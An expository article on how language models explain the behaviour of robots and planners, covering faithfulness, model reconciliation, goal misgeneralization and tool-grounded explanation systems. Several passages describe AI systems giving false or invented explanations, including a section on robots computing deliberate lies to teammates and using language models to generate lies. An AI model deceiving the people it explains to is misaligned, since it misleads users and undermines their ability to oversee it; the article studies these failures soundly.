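# When a language model explains another agent: whose model of the task the explanation reflects

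## The agent, the overseer and the reader

Many automated decisions come from specialist programs, such as a planner that routes a warehouse robot or a neural network that plays one video game. These programs choose actions but don't explain them in words. General language models write fluent English, so researchers have begun to show a language model what the specialist did and ask it why. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes one such system, in which users can ask about a trained program's behaviour and get answers in ordinary language. Other groups have pasted a robot's behaviour tree (a diagram of conditions and actions that the robot works through) into a language model's prompt. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) describes that approach as attractive but cautions that the language model's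 explanation is not guaranteed to match the tree's own reasoning.

The caveat matters because a language model has enough general knowledge about robots, games and errands to produce a sensible reason for almost any action without any information about the program that took it. Below, the *overseer* is the language model that explains, the *agent* or *specialist policy* is the program it explains, and the *reader* is the person who gets the explanation.

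### A robot in a corridor

In an invented example, a robot starts at the west end of a corridor ten cells long, with a parcel at the east end and boxes in the way. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the positions of the robot, the parcel and the boxes. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as step east. The *reward* is a number that the training software assigns after each action, 10 for reaching the parcel and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and training adjusts a neural network until its policy collects plenty of reward. After enough practice, the robot drives east, steers round the boxes and reaches the parcel nearly every time.

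An engineer could have used a planner for the same job, but then somebody would have had to write the task down. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) defines a *planning model* as a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩: the facts that can be true or false, the actions, the initial state, the goal, and the cost of each action. Every action has preconditions, facts it makes true and facts it makes false. For example, "step east from cell 3" requires the robot to be in cell 3 and cell 4 to be empty. It makes "robot in cell 4" true and "robot in cell 3" false. The planner searches for a plan, which is a low-cost sequence of actions that leads from I to a state where G holds. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) contrasts a plan, which covers one route from one starting point, with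 a policy, which gives an action for every state. Anyone can read the goal in the planner's file, but the trained network has no such file.

An operator gives a language model the log of one run by the trained robot, with the note "warehouse robot, fetches parcels", and asks why the robot went east. The language model's answer is "The robot went east because the parcel was there."

### Three models behind one sentence

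The explanation involves three models of the task. The *agent's model*, M_A, is the set of goals, costs and beliefs that drive the robot's choices. The *overseer's model*, M_O, is what the language model takes those goals, costs and beliefs to be, and the *reader's model*, M_H, is what the operator takes them to be. The overseer also has some guess at M_H, since it has to write its answer for a reader.

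The distinction between agent, overseer and reader adapts a scheme from Sreedharan and colleagues, who separate the robot's model, the human's model of the robot, and the robot's estimate of what the human thinks. In their setting the robot explains itself, so it can consult its own model and has to guess only at the human's, whereas an outside overseer has to guess at both.

Any of the three could have supplied the operator's answer.

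- **From M_A.** The overseer had logs of other runs in which someone moved the parcel and the robot followed it. The sentence reports what those runs showed about this robot.
- **From M_O.** The overseer had the note about fetching parcels and a general idea of what warehouse robots are for. The parcel lay east, the robot went east, and the overseer joined the two. It would have written the same about a robot that drives east whatever lies there.
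- **From M_H.** The operator had asked, "Why did it go east for the parcel?" The question gives away what the operator believes, and the overseer handed the belief back.

The wording is identical in all three cases, so no amount of rereading will tell the operator which one occurred.

The reader's model should determine which truths an explanation mentions. An operator who thinks the corridor is clear needs to hear about the boxes. Planning researchers have developed a method, model reconciliation, for telling people where their model of the agent differs from the agent's own. They use the same comparison to measure whether behaviour matches what an observer expected (explicability) and how quickly it reveals the agent's goal (legibility). An explanation goes wrong when the guess at M_H also supplies the reason given for the agent's behaviour. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that users may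 be satisfied with misleading explanations that fit what they want to hear, and they advise against training a system end to end on user satisfaction.

### Faithful, plausible, or true of the task

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly states what drove the agent's choice, and *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept conflating the two. They worried about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but wrong account of how the program reached it. They also argued that human ratings of explanations can measure only plausibility, because people who could check an explanation against the program's reasoning would not need the explanation.

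Explanations that help people do their jobs may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would come to trust the content-word highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation shorter than the process it describes leaves something out.

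An explanation can also be correct about the world but unfaithful to the agent. "East is the right way to go, because the parcel is there" is true of the task however the robot chooses its direction. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that distinguishes a sound argument for solving the task from an accurate description of how the model decided.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed that an explanation faithful to the model can differ from one faithful to the data. They trained a linear model on an American health survey to predict who would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but deliberately leaving out body mass index. They then divided the credit for each prediction among the features with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a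 joint payoff among players. Body mass index correctly got no credit when the calculation broke the correlations between features, since the model never used it. It did get credit when the calculation kept those correlations, because it is correlated with features the model used.

The second answer is not necessarily a mistake. Chen and colleagues also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and the calculation that kept correlations found more of the 40. For loan applicants who wanted to lower their predicted risk of default, the calculation that broke correlations gave much better advice. They concluded that the right choice depends on the use. Someone who asks why *this robot* went east wants an explanation of that robot's decision, which calls for the calculation that breaks correlations.

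Since nobody can watch the decision process directly, researchers have to assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. A popular proxy is *simulatability*: how much an explanation helps someone predict what the agent will do in other situations. In the version from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a person sees an input, the output and the explanation, and forms a mental model that assigns to each new input either a predicted output or "cannot tell". Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned the idea into a score. A predictor guesses the agent's answers to related questions, first without the explanation and then with it:

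score = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors, so the score is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. Mayne and colleagues measured scores between 0.11 and 0.37 for 18 language models that explained their own answers. Individual explanations can still mislead. GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It drove straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

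Simulatability has two weaknesses that matter here. Predictors may start solving the task themselves, so *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asks participants, under the label "very important", to guess the robot's answer and ignore their own opinion. The score also depends on which situations the researchers choose. If the parcel is at the east end of every test corridor, "it is after the parcel" and "it always drives east" lead to the same predictions and get the same score.

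### The replacement test

*Projection* is content in an explanation that comes from the overseer's assumptions and would stay the same if the agent's model were different. We can test for it by replacing the agent with one that has a different M_A, keeping the overseer, prompt and task the same, and asking the overseer to explain again. If the new robot heads for the east wall and the overseer still writes about the parcel, the mention of the parcel is projection.

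A projected explanation may happen to be right, since the first robot may really have been trying to get the parcel. The test shows whether the explanation depends on the agent, not whether it is true. A change in the explanation doesn't establish that it is accurate either, because an overseer given a different log can invent a different explanation to fit it.

The idea goes back at least to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones and drew the maps again. Some kinds of map changed a lot, but those from a method called Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, however much of the network the researchers randomized. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses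 no trained network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on explanations in words. They split the internal activity of language models into many components, had another language model describe what each component responds to, and scored each description by whether it picked out the right pieces of text. In many settings, components from networks with random weights scored about as well as components from trained ones. The descriptions could still be accurate, because a random network preserves some of the structure of its input text, and a description can capture that structure while revealing nothing about what a network learned in training. A high score therefore did not show whether a description reflected the agent or only the task.

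Agents that behave alike are harder to tell apart than a trained network and one with random weights. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the character starts on the left and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end of the level. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had fitted every successful training run equally well, so even a careful overseer who saw only those runs would have had no grounds for explaining a coin-seeking agent differently from one that was just going right.

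A formula that Langosco and colleagues use shows what fills the gap. Write τ for the observed behaviour and R for a candidate goal. An observer's confidence in R after watching is

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · η(R)

where η(R) is the observer's confidence beforehand and p(τ | R) is the probability of the behaviour if R is the goal. Suppose two goals make the behaviour equally likely. The p terms cancel when one divides one confidence by the other, and the ratio is exactly what it was before the observer saw anything. Wherever behaviour fails to discriminate, then, the answer comes from M_O.

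More runs of the same kind will not help, because a policy alone does not determine the rewards behind it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews the proofs. An observer who can take the reward as known can sometimes recover the agent's beliefs, as researchers have done for professional tennis players' beliefs about their serves. If the agent may also plan badly, its goal is harder to infer, since the same behaviour could come from pursuing one goal well or another badly. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), even watching the agent in many tasks may not settle which. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived limits on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour, even if the agent is assumed to be guided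 by a model of the world.

It helps to have evidence from inside the agent, or a situation in which the candidate goals would lead to different behaviour. Moving the coin created such a situation, but the agent might still have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "move right" over "move to the wall".

Some evaluation methods would penalise an overseer for telling such agents apart. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many of them rest on the assumption that two systems make the same decisions if and only if they reason the same way. Under that assumption, an explainer that gives different accounts of two systems that make the same decisions counts as unfaithful. The CoinRun agents show that "the same decisions" should mean the same decisions on all inputs, including untested ones. Even that standard may be too weak.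 Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a behavioural criterion supports only the conclusions that behaviour can tell apart, so two different mechanisms with the same outputs will pass as equally faithful.

### In what sense a network has a model

For a planner, M_A is a file, but a trained network is a large collection of numbers, none of them labelled "goal". People attribute goals and beliefs to the network anyway because doing so helps to predict it, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) formulates the stance mathematically and stresses that the same system can in general be interpreted as an agent in many ways. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) goes further and says that several attributions may predict equally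 well, and that there may be no fact about which of them the system really has. Each CoinRun agent, for example, had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

There is a result on the other side. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a model of its environment encoded in its policy, and that an outsider can extract it. The procedure sets the agent either-or goals. Whichever option the agent goes for is, roughly, the one more likely to succeed, and from many such choices one can work back to the probability P that a given action leads to a given state. The error in that estimate is at most

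√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the greatest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and δ is its failure rate relative to a perfect agent. For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the truth. For agents that optimise only the immediate next step, Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover anything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and agents that act partly at random, with a less accurate estimate for the random ones.

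This theorem is of little use for the corridor robot. The robot takes no instructions, so nobody can set it either-or goals. The procedure also recovers how the world works for an agent whose goals are already known, whereas the operator asked about the goal. For a specialist network, it is safest to read a claim about M_A as a summary of how the network would act across many situations, including ones it has never encountered. On this reading, "The robot's goal is the east end" means that if someone puts the parcel in cell 4, the robot will drive past it.

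## A robot that takes a longer route than its user expects

A planner's M_A is a file, so a program can read it instead of guessing at it. People may still find the planner's behaviour baffling, because they judge a plan against their own model of the task. Earlier planning software explained a plan by showing that it was correct according to the planner's file. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) called this a soliloquy, which suits an expert who knows the file but not a user with a different model. The paper proposed *model reconciliation* instead, in which the planner reveals just enough of the differences between the two models for the plan to make sense to the user.

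In an invented example, a robot has to get from (1,1) to (4,3) in a room of 4×4 cells, written (row, column). It moves one cell at a time and never diagonally. The user's floor plan shows an empty room, so the user expects 5 steps. But boxes fill the first three cells of row 2, so the robot goes along row 1 to column 4, down to row 4 and back one cell, which takes 7 steps.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
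|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | start → | → | → | ↓ |
| Row 2 | box | box | box | ↓ |
| Row 3 | | | | ↓ |
| Row 4 | | | goal | ← |

The robot can't behave as the user expects (explicability) here, because every 5-step route runs through a box. If the user asks why it took a longer route, the robot has to explain.

### When a plan counts as explained

The cost C(π, M) of plan π in model M is the sum of its action costs if π reaches the goal in M, and infinite otherwise. C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M. The robot's plan π* has the lowest cost in its own model, M_A, where C(π*, M_A) = C*(M_A) = 7. The same plan also costs 7 in the user's model, M_H, but C*(M_H) = 5, so the user is puzzled that the robot chose a plan that costs 2 more than necessary.

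An explanation is a set of changes that turns M_H into an updated model M_H′. Chakraborti and colleagues require the changes to shrink the gap:

C(π*, M_H′) − C*(M_H′) < C(π*, M_H) − C*(M_H)

The explanation is *complete* if the gap disappears, so that C(π*, M_H′) = C*(M_H′). The user then can't think of a better plan, which answers "why this plan and not some other?" for every alternative at once. The definition assumes that the user can plan as well as the planner.

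In the example, a complete explanation has to reveal all three boxes. Suppose the user still believes that row 2 is open in column c, where c is 1, 2 or 3. The user can then picture a route of c − 1 steps east, 3 steps down and 3 − c steps east, which totals 5 steps for every c. A user who knows only about the boxes in columns 1 and 2 will therefore ask why the robot didn't go down column 3. The gap stays at 2 until the user learns of the last box, so revealing one or two boxes doesn't meet even the looser requirement.

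### Searching through the differences

To find such changes automatically, Chakraborti and colleagues break each planning model into single statements, such as one fact about the start or one precondition of an action. The search then edits the user's model one statement at a time. It may add a statement only if M_A contains it, and delete one only if M_A does not, so every edit removes a disagreement between robot and user.

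The search starts from M_H and tries the models with the fewest edits first. For each model, it solves the planning problem and checks whether π* is optimal. The robot and user disagree about three cells, so there are 2³ = 8 models to consider. Only the model with all three boxes passes. The result is a *minimally complete explanation*, the shortest one that makes π* optimal in the user's model.

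Giving the user the full list of differences would be quicker, but the list could include irrelevant ones. If there were also a box at (4,1) that the user didn't know about, it would be a fourth entry, although it has nothing to do with the route. Listing only the differences that concern actions in the plan would also be quicker, but here that list is empty, because the robot and user agree about every move the robot makes and disagree only about cells it avoids.

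A complete explanation can stop working when the user learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, but the user doesn't know that. To carry a block, the robot picks it up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. Telling the user that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify the tucking step. But if the user later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because the user sees no step that lowers it.

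A *monotonic* explanation remains complete whatever else the user learns about M_A. The shortest one for Fetch states that tucking the arm lowers the torso and that driving requires a lowered torso. The search for this explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting from M_A and looking for the largest set of differences that the robot can leave unmentioned without the plan ever ceasing to be optimal. The remaining differences are the explanation. In the room with the boxes, the minimally complete explanation is already monotonic.

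Chakraborti and colleagues tested the algorithms on standard planning problems after deleting random parts of the user's model. With ten differences in a block-stacking task, the minimally complete explanations had two or three statements and the monotonic ones had three to five. But in a delivery task with five differences, the explanations had to include four or all five. The search also takes much longer as differences accumulate. One block-stacking problem took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

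They therefore tested a faster version, which replaces the full check for the cheapest plan with simpler checks. It can stop as soon as the plan the user had in mind no longer works. In the room, if the user had pictured the robot going down column 1, the faster version could stop after revealing the box there, and the user would then ask about column 2. In two of the four delivery problems, it returned three statements where a complete explanation needed five. Such an explanation is incomplete, but everything in it is still true of M_A because the rules about edits have not changed.

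### How people gave and used these explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in a follow-up with the same main title. In the study's scenario, a robot is inside a damaged building, and a human commander outside has only the old map.

In one experiment, participants played the robot. They saw the true map, the commander's map and a plan, and marked the changes to the commander's map that would show the plan was correct and the best available. Each participant explained 12 plans. The 12 participants who received only that instruction mostly marked every difference between the maps. The researchers also asked another 10 to use as little information as possible, and this group mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Participants agreed more readily that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added notes in their own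 words, some of which compared the plan's cost with that of an alternative.

In the other experiment, 27 people played the commander. They looked at a route on a possibly outdated map and had to decide whether it was the best one or merely one that worked. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. People who asked for explanations mostly answered correctly afterwards. On a few maps the researchers supplied explanations that showed only that the route would work, and people generally noticed that these didn't prove it was the best. Most participants also said they had come to trust the robot more. When the robot took a route that was already the best on the participant's own map, people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The researchers attributed this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and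 partly to people being imperfect planners. The second reason counts against the assumption that users plan as well as the software does.

The experiment shows that readers can use true differences and can spot an incomplete set of them. The robot never gave a false difference, so the experiment couldn't show whether readers would spot one. The scoring would not have revealed the mistake either, because a participant who accepted an invented reason why the robot's route was the best would have answered "best" and earned the 50 points.

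### An overseer without the map

Suppose a language model explains the route using the log of the 7-step run and the user's floor plan, but without the robot's map. It writes, "The robot gets an extra penalty of 3 for entering row 2 before column 4."

If this toll is added to the user's model, the 5-step routes cost 5 + 3 = 8, while the robot's route still costs 7. The robot's route is then the lowest-cost plan in that model, so the explanation is complete. But it is false, because this robot incurs no such toll. It also takes only one update, while the true explanation takes three, so a search for the shortest complete explanation would return the toll instead of the boxes unless its edits had to come from M_A.

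How much shorter the toll explanation is than the true one depends on the language they are written in. If the planner's file lists a separate cost for each of the three moves into row 2, the toll requires changes to all three and loses its advantage. In English, the true explanation also fits into one sentence, "Boxes fill row 2 up to column 4", so the two are about equally short. A preference for shorter explanations may therefore favour the false one or neither, but not the true one.

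Another possible explanation, besides the toll, is "The robot has to pass the charging point at (3,4)", which changes only the goal. In an empty room, the robot takes 5 steps to reach (3,4) and 2 more to reach (4,3), so the 7-step route is again optimal.

To tell these explanations apart, somebody has to change the room and let the robot update its map. The table gives the route each explanation predicts.

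| Explanation | Room as it is | Box in column 2 removed | Extra box at (2,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes in columns 1 to 3 | 7 steps | 5 steps | no route |
| Toll of 3 | 7 steps | 7 steps | 5 steps |
| Charging point at (3,4) | 7 steps | 7 steps | 7 steps |

With the box in column 2 gone, the real robot goes straight down column 2 and arrives in 5 steps. A robot that paid the toll would still go round, because crossing early would cost it 8. The real robot's direct route therefore rules out both the toll and the charging point as explanations. The last column shows how believing in the toll could mislead a user. If somebody leaves a box at (2,4), the user will expect the robot to pay the toll and cross, but the real robot is stuck.

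Requiring the plan to be optimal in the updated model guarantees only that a user who accepts the explanation and reasons correctly will find the plan sensible. This is a precise form of plausibility, and it does not make the explanation true. The explanation is faithful because the rules about edits take every update from M_A. The user's model affects only which true statements the planner selects. An overseer without access to M_A can't apply those rules. It can still check its explanation against M_H, but a false explanation may pass that check. A language model that only puts a planner's computed updates into words keeps the explanation faithful.

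The guarantee concerns only the agent, so an explanation that meets it can still be false about the world. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) lists the assumptions that usually go unstated in this work, and the first is that the agent's model is correct. If a faulty sensor had put the box in column 2 on the robot's map when the cell was empty, "There is a box in column 2" would be false of the room but would still faithfully explain the route.

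### Explanations that are false on purpose

Chakraborti and colleagues had already noted in 2017 that without the rules about edits, a planner could give explanations it knew to be untrue. *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) points out that a robot can do this without malice, while cooperating with a person. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018), an early version of the same work, describes a case much like the toll. A rescuer in a collapsed building takes a roundabout path, and a teammate with the old map asks why. Rubble blocks the direct path in several places, so mentioning only one of them would not explain the detour. The rescuer could explain it in a single message by falsely saying that the door on the left is blocked.

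The researchers asked 147 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk whether this lie was acceptable. One group imagined lying to a human teammate, another judged a robot that lied to its human teammate, and a third imagined lying to a robot. Opinion leaned towards acceptance, most clearly in the third group, where about 60% were in favour. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, only the third group still approved on balance. Across all the scenarios, which included other ways of misleading a teammate, most people were either for or against.

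The same participants judged a summary saying that the left and right blocks have no connection in the upper part of the map, which was accurate but played no part in the planning. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected, and support was higher when a robot gave or received the explanation. This summary is easier to defend than the story about the door because the planner's map implies it, and opening a connection there could change the route. Like "Boxes fill row 2 up to column 4", it is faithful to the model from which the robot plans, though not to the steps of its search.

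Sreedharan and colleagues explain that a lie can be computed by running the same search but allowing any edit, true or false. In the 4×4 room, there are 8 models to consider when every edit has to be true, but 2¹⁶ = 65,536 when each of the 16 cells may be open or boxed, not counting invented features such as a toll or a charging point. They observe that telling the truth may therefore be computationally easier. They also treat minimal explanations as a possible case of lying by omission, since these leave the user's irrelevant mistakes in place. For example, a user who is never told about the box at (4,1) will go on believing that the cell is free.

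Telling the truth is easier than lying for the planner, because it can quickly list its real differences from the user but has to work to invent others. An overseer without M_A lacks that list but knows many general reasons why robots take detours, so the truth is no longer easier to tell. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest using language models to create lies that need new facts or actions, because such models can supply related concepts that fit the task. A language model that explains a robot from its log alone may also be supplying concepts that merely fit the task, although nobody has decided to deceive the user.

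### When the robot is unsure what the user believes

The original method requires the exact contents of M_H, which no robot has. Sreedharan and colleagues relax this by marking some statements in the user's model as uncertain and attaching a probability to each. With k uncertain statements there are 2ᵏ models that the user might have. The *robustness* of an explanation E is the total probability of those in which it works:

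R(E) = Σ P(M), summed over every candidate M in which π* is the cheapest plan once E has been added

Suppose the user doesn't know about the boxes in columns 1 and 3, but there is a 60% chance that they noticed the one in column 2. An explanation that mentions only columns 1 and 3 has a robustness of 0.6. One that mentions all three has a robustness of 1, and Sreedharan and colleagues call such an explanation *conformant*.

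They avoid checking all 2ᵏ candidates by building two extreme models, one in which every uncertain statement makes the task as easy as possible and one in which every uncertain statement makes it as hard as possible. If the plan is the shortest in the easy model and still works in the hard one, it is the shortest in every candidate, because no candidate allows a shorter route than the easy model does. When the robot has mentioned only columns 1 and 3, column 2 is still open in the easy model, which leaves a 5-step route, so the check fails. The check succeeds once the robot has mentioned all three columns.

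A conformant explanation may tell people what they already know, which Sreedharan and colleagues say can annoy them and reduce their trust. The robot can first ask, "Do you know about the box in column 2?" It then mentions two boxes if the user says yes and three otherwise. If the probability of a yes is 0.6, the robot mentions an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 boxes, but the user has to answer a question.

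Vasileiou and colleagues represent the user's degrees of belief as logical statements with weights. The probability of a possible world is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the statements that are true in it. If "column 2 is open" is the only statement and has weight 2, the user believes it with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. A good explanation raises the probability the user gives to whatever needs explaining, and conflicts as little as possible with what the user already believes.

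Vasileiou and colleagues still require everything the explanation adds to come from the agent's own knowledge. This restriction matters more when explanations that conflict less with the user's beliefs are preferred. A user who is sure that the room is empty has to give up three beliefs to accept the explanation about the boxes, but if they have no firm opinion about the robot's costs, they can accept the one about the toll without giving up any. Without the restriction, a preference for low conflict would also favour the toll explanation, which is false.

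The robot could also do without M_H and learn from feedback which messages make a step understandable to users. In the version that Sreedharan and colleagues describe, the messages contain only information about the robot's own model, so they remain true. If a language model were free to compose the messages, feedback would reward a false explanation about a toll as readily as a true one about a box, as long as both satisfied users. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) see this danger in working without an explicit model of the user.

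All these methods treat M_H as uncertain and M_A as known, whereas the overseer is uncertain about M_A. For cases where nobody knows the true model, Chakraborti and colleagues suggested in 2017 that an explainer could consider several possible models and narrow them down in conversation with the user. The overseer can also adapt the idea of a conformant explanation by listing the models that could have produced the run and asserting only what they have in common. The boxes, the toll and the charging point have no single update in common, but if the robot plans well, they all imply that every 5-step route either fails to do the robot's job or costs it at least 2 more than the user thinks. The overseer can conclude this from a log of one run, but can't tell from that log which of the three explanations is right.

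## Explanations drawn from the agent's own model or simulator

The overseer that invented a toll had only a log of one run. If it could inspect the robot's map or query the planner, it wouldn't have to guess. In several systems from 2026, a program computes the reason from M_A and a language model handles the conversation. This reduces, but does not eliminate, the ways the language model's own assumptions can enter the explanation.

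### A planner with more goals than time

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, built an assistant for planning tasks in which the user can't achieve every goal. In their small example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match both fall in the evening. A solver computes two kinds of goal set from the planner's file. A *conflict* is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, but dropping any one makes the rest achievable. The only conflict here is {dinner, match}. A *correction* is a set of goals the user could drop to make all the others achievable, with none dropped needlessly. The corrections here are {dinner} and {match}.

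Suppose the current plan includes the match, and the parent asks, "How can I find time to cook dinner?"

1. A language model sorts the question into one of six types, in this case "How can this goal be satisfied?", and picks out the goal, dinner.
2. The interface tells the parent how it has understood the question.
3. The solver finds the corrections that keep dinner, and returns {match}.
4. A second language model receives the question, the conflicts and the corrections, and writes, "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

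The reason comes from the solver, while the language models (both GPT-4.1-mini) interpret the question and word the answer. If somebody edits the planner's file to move the match to the morning, the conflict disappears from the solver's output, regardless of a language model's assumptions about family evenings.

Fouilhé and colleagues asked 131 people to plan a family's day with 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. Participants had 15 minutes to find the combination of goals that was worth the most points and could be achieved together. The 66 people who used the language models scored 20.8 out of 27 on average. The other 65, who picked from fixed questions and got answers from templates, scored 20.5, and the difference was not statistically significant. The language-model group rated their explanations as significantly more helpful. Ratings can't show whether the answers matched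 the solver's output, and the scores are only a weak check on this, because participants could also find out by trial and error which goals fit together.

The second language model can invent reasons, because the conflict list records that dinner and the match clash but not why. If the parent asks, "Why can't I do both?", the software may pass the question to that model without consulting the solver again. An answer about evening traffic would sound sensible but have no basis in the planner's file. The model is instructed to use only the conflicts and corrections, but Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether its summaries were correct.

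### A robot that works out what its user has wrong

Model reconciliation normally requires a description of what the user believes. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, do without one. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people with motor impairments. Someone who asks it, "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" presumably believes that it knows what a cup is, can see this one and is able to grasp it. A language model compares those beliefs with the robot's records in a fixed order:

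1. Does the robot's database include this kind of object? If not, the robot says that it doesn't know the object.
2. Is the action available now? If so, the robot says that nothing is stopping it.
3. Has the robot located such an object in the scene? If not, it says so.
4. Is the action on the list of blocked actions? If so, the robot names the missing precondition, such as having to hold the thermos before pouring from it. If not, it says that it has no training in that action.

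The records supply the facts, and the language model matches the user's "greenish cup" to an entry such as "green_mug". The question implies that the robot can't do something, and an overseer without the records could easily accept this and invent an obstacle. Step 2 guards against this common error.

The user can also correct the robot. If it says a drawer is already open and the user replies that the drawer is closed, the software overwrites the record. An explanation faithful to a mistaken M_A is useful here because it shows the user which belief to fix.

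Besch and colleagues tested the system in simulation on 40 situations, three times each. It was right every time about which objects the robot had or hadn't located, and 79% of the time about missing preconditions. It was also right in 78% of its suggestions for getting round a problem. Many of the errors about preconditions seemed to come from unusual names. The database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an Ikea bag. Adding a small dictionary of such names raised accuracy on missing preconditions to 92%.

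Such a mismatch can produce a false statement about the robot. If the language model fails to connect "cabinet" with "ikea_bagganas" at step 1, the robot will say that it doesn't know what a cabinet is. The user will take this as a fact about M_A, although the language model made the mistake when interpreting a name.

The researchers also checked whether common sense would have been enough by giving the same language model the questions and a photograph of each scene, but not the robot's records. It did considerably worse on every test, so the correct explanations depended on M_A. This control comes close to the replacement test. A stricter version would keep the photograph and the question but alter the records, such as by marking a closed microwave as open, and check that the explanation changed.

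### A rover planner and the word "because"

In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026) worked with a planner inspired by VIPER, a NASA rover designed to look for ice on the Moon. The planner uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many possible futures, concentrates on the promising ones, and keeps a tree that estimates how good each choice is. The language model can rerun the planner with a new start time or a different order of sites. It can also consult the mission documents and source code, and simulate a plan repeatedly at random speeds to see how often the rover finishes within 24 hours.

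Using GPT-5.4 as the assistant, the researchers measured what share of the factual claims in the answers to 115 questions had support in the planner's data and outputs.

| What the assistant had | Claims with support |
|---|---|
| The question only | 26.7% |
| Instructions as well | 56.1% |
| Instructions and tools for running the planner | 72.6% |
| Instructions, tools and documents | 90.9% |

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the answers. On 50 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, it agreed with them 87.8% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.621, just above the researchers' threshold of 0.6. When they swapped the two models' roles, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels only half the time (kappa −0.095), so its score of 65.3% for Opus is unreliable. Reading the answers was more informative. When asked how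 much time was left under the 24-hour limit, GPT-5.4 correctly gave 3.85 hours. Opus added a breakdown by segment, including a figure of 1.4 hours that no tool had produced.

Ho and colleagues' measure of faithfulness concerns the planner's outputs, but a faithful explanation in the sense used so far has to state what drove the choice. The planner shortlists ten drill sites by a weighted sum of the expected scientific value of the ice and the uncertainty about it. It then compares all 720 ordered routes through three of those sites and picks the feasible one with the shortest expected time. Suppose the assistant wrote, "The rover will drill at these three sites because they have valuable ice." The planner's data might well support both claims in that sentence, but travel time determined which three of the ten sites the planner chose. A judge who checked the two claims but ignored the "because"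 would pass the explanation.

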